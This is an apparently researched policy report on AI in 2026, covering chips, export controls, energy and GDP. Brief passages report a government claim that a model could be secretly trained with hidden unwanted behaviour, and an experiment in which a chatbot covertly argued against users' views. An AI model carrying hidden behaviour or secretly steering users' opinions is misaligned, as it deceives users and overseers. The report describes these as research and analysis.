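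The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under a different law, from 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges split 2–1 on 25 September. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. It left the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

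The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin also considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, while the appeals court considered only the exclusion from military systems. Refusing a product for military use is much easier to justify than forbidding a maker of aircraft parts to use it for payroll. But the courts still disagree about the government's motive and about whether a supplier's own restrictions can make it a security risk.

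The technical case for calling Anthropic a risk weakened during the litigation. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly train unwanted behaviour into a model before delivery. Testing can't fully rule that out, but the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic in particular.

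The exclusion from military systems remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...* that seventeen former officials from both parties support the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

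### Dependence in both directions

A state that relies on a private model depends on the company's terms and can't switch quickly. In February an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be hard to replace because rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove it. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had been moved, and a month later Sankar said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Michael also said that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men had reason to play down the disruption, but the switch clearly took months.

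Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Having several suppliers protects the military if one falls behind or refuses a request, but it would help much less if all of them refused the same use. Only a model that the state built and ran itself would remove that risk entirely.

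The company depends on the state's goodwill too, for much more than its contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, while Anthropic's revenue was $14 billion a year, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Losing it would have cost less than 1% of revenue. But Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, mainly because defence contractors and other customers might leave. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. Lin's early order limited the damage, so the estimate remains a forecast by the company that was suing. Even so, other suppliers now know that refusing a government demand may put their private business at risk.

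Neither side could cut ties completely. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news outlets reported that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had started using Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that other agencies also wanted the model, but the White House had not told them whether they could use it.

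### Whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

Governments also worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Researchers therefore measure "uplift", or how much more people achieve with AI than with the help they could get without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups then worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with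 five in the other group (nearly 7%), which was not a significant difference.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

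The trial's results may not apply to the models of late 2026, which are much better at long tasks and at working out what went wrong. Better models might still not help novices much, though, if lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. The results also don't cover trained biologists, who already have that skill and might gain more from advice. Only a new trial could show how much current models help, and such trials take months, so their results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

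Developers can't wait that long to decide how to protect a new model. Anthropic uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. This is consistent with the trial, because the model is a year newer and a developer can reasonably take precautions without proof of uplift.

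In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic was also judging a model it wants to sell. The trial and the thresholds concern what people could do with AI, and are not evidence that anyone has used it to make a weapon. The case for government action on biology therefore rests on forecasts, but the harm could be so large that waiting for proof would be reckless.

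### Influence operations and persuasion

An influence operation is a covert attempt to change opinion or politics, usually in another country. There is clear evidence that states use AI for these operations, but much less evidence that this changes many people's minds. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026).

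According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. Both campaigns used AI for some of the writing and forging, but their methods were old. The fake research centre and invented journalists gave readers more reason to believe the material than a large number of comments did. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so it can't measure how many readers believed the claims or count the campaigns that used other models.

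Two papers from 2026 measured AI's persuasiveness directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, whereas a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21.

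The most likely explanation is attention. Someone in an open debate hears one argument after another and has to answer them, while a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe may never get to economic policy. A foreign government can rarely get strangers to sit through a long political conversation, so its posts and comments would probably have less effect than the 21-point result suggests. The stealth method requires control of the chatbot, which a developer has but a foreign propagandist normally lacks. One point could still decide a close vote if a chatbot with many millions of users leaned the same way with all of them, but the experiment measured views on a policy, not how people voted.

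## Dependence on chips, data centres and foreign suppliers

Replacing the chips and machines that AI models depend on can take years, because only a few companies in a few countries make them. By comparison, the Pentagon needed months to replace one AI model with another.

### The supply chain

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. A fabrication plant uses them to make processors, usually to another company's design. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. A data centre houses, powers and cools thousands of finished chips.

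| Step | Leading supplier | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker of the most advanced kind |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70% of revenue from making chips for other companies, 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 62% of shipments, mid-2025 |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | About 26 times Huawei's output of AI computing power, 2026 |
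| Data centres | United States | 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 |
| Electricity | China | About a third of world generation, 2024 |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (United States) | Strongest models of late 2026 |

The market research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint estimated the shares for fabrication and memory. The figures for chip design and data centres come from Epoch AI.

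No country controls the whole supply chain. American companies design the best chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan using Dutch machines, and most of their memory comes from South Korea. Model developers also depend on other companies, sometimes on rivals. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic among the users of a huge data centre in Tennessee whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, which also develops models.

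### Measuring concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

In mid-2025 SK Hynix had 62% of HBM shipments, the American company Micron 21% and South Korea's Samsung 17%. The index was therefore 62² + 21² + 17² = 4,574. These shares change quickly, but the conclusion would hold even if the three companies had equal shares, which would give an index of 3,333. The index for the most advanced lithography machines is 10,000, the maximum, because one company supplies them all.

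The index can understate political risk because it treats companies under the same government as separate suppliers. SK Hynix and Samsung compete with each other, but the South Korean government could restrict exports by both. Treating them as one supplier with a 79% share raises the index to 6,682. The index also does not measure how long a new supplier would need to enter the market, which for advanced lithography is probably more than a decade.

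### How concentration becomes political leverage

A supplier's leverage from cutting off a customer depends on how long the customer takes to find a substitute and how much it loses in the meantime. Stockpiles weaken that leverage. The best AI chip Huawei made in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up that stock in 2026.

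Governments can put pressure on other countries through companies they don't own. American export law covers some foreign goods made with American technology, so the US government can limit what a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. It has also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, a policy school in Cambridge, calls this kind of pressure "weaponized interdependence". China has leverage of its own through the rare earth metals that electronics makers need.

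A government weakens this leverage by using it, because customers then have a reason to develop alternatives. This is the main objection to American chip controls.

### The computing gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI compares computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same processing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, using this unit. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside.

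Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site in China had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3% to 12%. On 27 November Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers the central figure to 5.5%. The paper projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

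Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the United States and China. China has received about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the growth in world capacity at about 3.3 times a year. If American capacity grew at that rate, China is about 20 months behind. That gap limits how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but they can still build strong models. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 chips, far fewer than Horinger has.

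The gap in new chips is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are almost seven times as powerful on average, so its output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, against 880,000 for Huawei. This comparison is based on chip specifications, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature, although it partly compensates by linking more chips into one system.

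Memory is Huawei's main constraint. About half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Even so, Huawei's chips are good enough to run finished models commercially. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, says they already handle substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample DeepSeek published, the model typically began to answer in about 0.28 seconds and then produced 138 tokens, or word fragments, per second. Training a model is harder because tens of thousands of chips must work together for weeks. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim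 that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

### US export controls in late 2026

An export control is a government rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners, or requires a licence for it. It can cover AI models as well as chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has repeatedly changed the limits. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*.

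In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, relaxed them further. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews licence applications for the stronger H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change does not cover more advanced chips.

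Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips there and BIS approved 879,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Those approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as allegedly linked to the Chinese military. But the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

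The US government also takes a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from selling weaker chips there. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China if the government received 25%, and that AMD would get the same terms. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the government imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

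Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees that the US administration had once proposed taking 50% of the revenue from Nvidia's chip sales to China. He suggested 15% and finally accepted 25%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). Nvidia has licences for nearly 580,000 H200s, but there has been little revenue to share because the US and Chinese governments both restrict the trade and very few have been sold.

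The US government's quarter share of the price of H200 chips sold to Chinese buyers is hard to justify on security grounds, because the chips provide the same computing power with or without the payment. The rate came from negotiation, whereas a textbook tax on an externality would be based on an estimate of the harm. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might want to block.

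Controls on shipments also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies need a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever the companies are located. A Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials think chips sold there are more likely to end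 up elsewhere. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the sale. BIS skipped the usual public comment period, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Congress may go further. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that the 2027 defence bill has included chip restrictions called the AI OVERWATCH Act since July, and that Nvidia and AMD have lobbied the administration to weaken or remove them.

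### Whether controls preserve the American lead

Supporters argue that China can't make enough chips, so each one it buys abroad narrows the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Companies applied to send more than that in six months, so the scenario is realistic. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so even the 580,000 chips Nvidia has licences to sell would equal two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

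Critics reply that export controls create a protected market for Huawei and push Chinese developers to make its chips work, and DeepSeek is their best example. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) argue that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, while Huawei lacks a leading model developer to show what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek's software for these chips is free to use, so every Chinese developer can benefit from it.

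Both sides are partly right, but China's own chips have not yet closed the gap in volume. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not catch up. Without ASML's best machines, Huawei's manufacturer fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make in 2028, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing output.

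Looser controls may also fail to stop China from replacing American chips with its own. Beijing limits purchases of the H200 even where Washington permits them, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress shows how China is rebuilding an AI...* describes growing requirements for Chinese buyers to use local chips. American controls may have convinced Chinese leaders that they needed their own chip industry, but removing them now would not make American supply look dependable.

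Smugglers get finished chips past the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, almost nine times the power of the chips at Horinger. The evidence is therefore stronger for controls on lithography machines and HBM, because they limit how many chips China can make for itself. The gap in finished chips exists despite a good deal of smuggling.

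Gertz and Kilcrease worry that countries cut off by the United States will build on Chinese equipment. This risk did not look pressing in September 2026, when Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). By December, though, TechNode was reporting that Huawei's cloud business had started renting out computing on its newest chips abroad.

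### Countries without frontier models or advanced chips

Most governments outside the United States and China depend on foreign companies for both chips and models, and on the decisions of foreign officials. The November rule can delay or prevent data centres in Malaysia and Brazil, although neither country had a vote on it.

The Bennett School argues that talk of an arms race serves these countries badly because it makes them seem to face a choice between Washington and Beijing. It advises them to identify exactly where they depend on a single supplier and reduce the worst of those dependencies. Governments can buy from domestic companies, support open models and enforce competition law, since a market with few sellers is more vulnerable to disruption. Vietnam combines a national technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships. The essay considers Britain's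 approach incoherent because Britain wants its own AI companies to grow while signalling that it will go easier on the dominant foreign ones.

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) is more optimistic about smaller countries catching up. She expects defence spending and fear of dependence to help them build AI industries. A fall in AI share prices could also help if it moved attention from expensive frontier models to cheap open ones. Countries would then compete on how well they use AI, where the leaders have less of an advantage. She also warns that countries could end up with incompatible systems and more distrust, and acknowledges that her forecast is speculative.

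An open model reduces dependence on its developer, because a government that has downloaded the model can keep running it whatever the developer decides. But the government still needs chips to run it. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would put more computing power in Europe without changing who makes the chips. Full independence is unrealistic for almost every country, so it makes more sense to secure several suppliers, or to become hard to replace at one step of chip production, as the Netherlands has.

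### Electricity

China's advantage is in electricity, but plentiful power can't make up for a shortage of good chips, as Horinger shows. The United States can get the chips but struggles to connect them to the grid.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use more than twice as much by 2030. But data centres cluster together, and in Virginia they used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. The chips now running at Horinger need 170 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about as much as 140,000 American homes use. A developer can build a data centre in about two years, while a new power line or power station often takes much longer.

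When demand for electricity grows faster than supply, everyone on the grid may pay more. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available at peak demand. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $329 for the year starting in June 2026, and PJM's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase. For a household that uses 2 kilowatts (0.002 megawatts) at the peak, the extra $300 would add 60 cents a day, or about $18 a month, if its supplier passed on the full amount.

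New power lines can also raise bills if utilities spread the cost over all customers. But a data centre can lower bills if the grid has spare capacity and the data centre pays a fair share of the fixed costs. In America, the outcome depends largely on state rules. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for lines left idle by a cancelled project. The same year, Texas passed a law that lets grid operators cut off large new data centres in an emergency, before homes lose power.

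National governments want data centres built quickly because they see computing power as a security asset. People living nearby get the noise, the power lines and possibly higher bills, while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. Local officials therefore have good reason to refuse permission or ask for payment.

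## What AI investment adds to economic growth

Spending on data centres is now large enough to affect US economic growth. But estimates of AI investment's share of that growth in 2025 and 2026 range from most of it to almost none, mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment.

### How much companies are spending

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $410 billion on such assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October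 2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

By late October 2026, these four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, and much of it will not happen soon because the total includes leases of up to 30 years.

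Companies' total capital spending is only a rough guide to AI investment in the United States. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), point out that Amazon also builds warehouses, and that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its physical assets at the end of 2025. The totals also include construction abroad and leave out the data centres that companies increasingly lease. The Harvard economist Jason Furman instead adds up all American spending on data centres and on computers and communications equipment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he puts the total at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of the economy, which is already more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached.

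### How investment enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Investment includes buildings, machinery, software and research. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* explains that it excludes things a company uses up at once, such as electricity.

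Suppose a company builds a data centre in Ohio for $100. It spends $70 on servers from Taiwan and Mexico and $30 on American builders and electricians. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $70, so GDP rises by $30. Statisticians subtract the $70 to remove the foreign-made servers they already counted under investment, so the imports themselves don't reduce GDP.

The $70 is close to the real figure. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending on data centres goes on imports. The import share is about 90% for computers but only 10% for construction. The true American share may be a little higher than the official figures, because Nvidia designs its chips in California and earns large profits on imported servers. If the national accounts do not fully record that income as an export of services, they understate American output.

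The $30 also raises growth only once. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP is again $30 higher than without it, but no higher than the year before. Investment has to keep rising to keep adding to growth.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The United States reports quarterly economic growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if that quarter's pace lasted a year. Economists usually give AI's contribution either in percentage points or as a share of total growth.

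The highest estimates do not subtract imports. In September 2025 Furman calculated that 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of that year came from information processing equipment and software. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond later attributed nearly the same share of GDP growth to AI investment. But the equipment and software categories include photocopiers, medical instruments and ordinary office software, as well as a great deal of imported equipment.

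In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtracted imports of technology products from investment in computers, related equipment and software. This lowered technology's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. They estimated that technology accounted for an average of around 20% of growth over the first nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply nearer 15%. Consumer spending contributed slightly more than technology in the first quarter and much more in the next two.

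Soto and colleagues used a slightly different method, adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. They scaled the imports down because some imported computers are laptops for households, which don't count as investment. For example, if capital goods made up 60% of all imported capital and consumer goods, Soto and colleagues would count 60% of the imported computers. The table shows both sets of results, alongside the growth figures the government had reported when the economists were writing.

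| Quarter | US growth (%) | Technology investment after imports (percentage points) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −0.6 | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8 | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3 | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5 | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1 | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |

The last quarter of 2025 shows why shares of growth are misleading. Before imports, the Fed economists' figure was 0.75 percentage points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That is one and a half times the growth of the entire economy. After imports, it was 0.14 points, or 28% of growth. The government has since revised growth in that quarter down to 0.2%, which would make the same 0.14 points 70% of growth. A share can therefore be large just because the rest of the economy did badly, so percentage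 points are the safer measure.

The choice of categories also affects the estimate, though less than imports do. Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, compares three definitions using growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Under the broadest, technology investment accounts for 50% of growth. Counting only computers and software gives 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers that to 36%. Imports make less difference here than in the Italian study partly because Knightley adjusts for the soaring price of chips, which raises the import bill without increasing the number of chips imported.

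These figures show where growth came from, but not how much smaller the economy would be without AI, because some of the builders and electricians would have found other work. To estimate that, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He added the data centre spending above its earlier trend and let interest rates respond. In the model, GDP was about 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the extra spending, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage points lower.

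Furman produced both the best-known high estimate and one of the lowest. They are compatible because the 92% is a share of half a year's growth, before subtracting imports, while the 0.3% is the total effect on the size of the economy since mid-2024, after accounting for imports and higher interest rates. Over those two and a quarter years, the 0.3% averages a little over 0.1 percentage points a year.

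Goldman Sachs economists led by Jan Hatzius reached a similar estimate, that AI spending has raised US growth by about 0.1 percentage points, according to a Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*. In the same week of November, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo put the contribution at about 1.3 points, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports. His figure is close to other estimates that ignore imports, such as J.P. Morgan's 2025 estimate of 1.1 points.

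The lower estimates are more useful for policy, because a government deciding whether to support data centres needs to know what the economy would lose without them. But Furman stresses that his result comes from a single model. The result also excludes any productivity gains.

### The figures for late 2026

US GDP grew at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November. BEA's first estimate was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software and consumers.

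In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in information processing equipment and 9.6% in software (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). BEA then raised the software figure, which accounted for much of the upward revision to investment. It made the change mainly because of new data on prices (IANS, 2026, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*). If software prices rose less than BEA had thought, the same dollars bought more software. The revision is therefore weak evidence that companies spent more on AI than BEA had first believed.

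BEA counts data centres as business structures, along with offices and factories. Business investment grew by 16.1%, and structures contributed 1.8 percentage points of that, according to a Chinese news report by 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*. Data centres probably account for most of the structures contribution. Furman finds that over the past year, spending on business construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22%. But construction is a small part of a data centre's cost, so equipment matters far more to the total.

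Much of that equipment was imported. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted, according to economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026). On this calculation, AI hardware and software directly contributed almost nothing to that quarter's very fast growth.

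Chinn's comparison probably goes too far in that direction. It leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where most of the work is American, and includes imported chips that end up in cars or phones. Timing also distorts the figures for any single quarter. If servers arrive in September and a company installs them in October, the imports appear in one quarter and the equipment investment in the next. The servers count as inventories in between, but economists who look only at equipment miss them. An average over a year or more is much more reliable.

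### What would remain after the building stops

AI can raise GDP in three ways: companies build data centres, they sell AI services that run in them, and the customers become more productive. The contribution from construction is certain to stop when building stops, but the other two may continue.

The growth that comes from building would fade if spending stopped rising, even if it didn't fall. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects the boost to US growth to peak around the turn of the year and then weaken, although it forecasts that AI investment worldwide will rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027. Building is unlikely to stop altogether while people use AI, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and owners must replace them.

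Sales of AI services can continue as long as the data centres run. How they count towards GDP depends on the buyer. When a consumer pays $20 for a chatbot, consumer spending rises by $20. When a foreign company rents an American server, exports rise. But when an American carmaker pays for the same chatbot, the payment is a cost of making cars and doesn't add to GDP directly. It affects GDP only if the carmaker produces more, or produces the same amount with fewer other inputs.

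Carpinelli and colleagues think these sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment did. They estimate that one rack of 72 Nvidia processors costs $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building and cooling, plus about $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, the lowest list price among three cloud companies for renting one was $6.6 million a year. At that price, the owner would recover its money in about eight months, but the economists estimate roughly a year because large customers get discounts and some processors stand idle or fail.

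This calculation assumes that data centres stay full and that prices hold, both of which are less likely if companies build too many. It also assumes that most of the services go to final users. Consumers are a small part of that demand so far. Knightley cites bank data in which only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Other customers include AI developers who rent processors to train new models. The national accounts treat this training as investment in research, and sales to these developers would shrink if the boom faded.

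Industry output data give firmer evidence that AI services already add to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured growth by what each industry produced, rather than by who bought the output. Technology industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. This is higher than their estimate from investment alone, as expected if the industry also earns money from equipment it already has. But these figures cover the whole technology sector, most of which existed long before chatbots.

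Productivity gains from using AI would last longest, because a company that has learned to do the same work in less time can keep doing so. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on data up to June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that this effect is still small across the economy, but they expect it to become large eventually.

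### Why governments protect the spending

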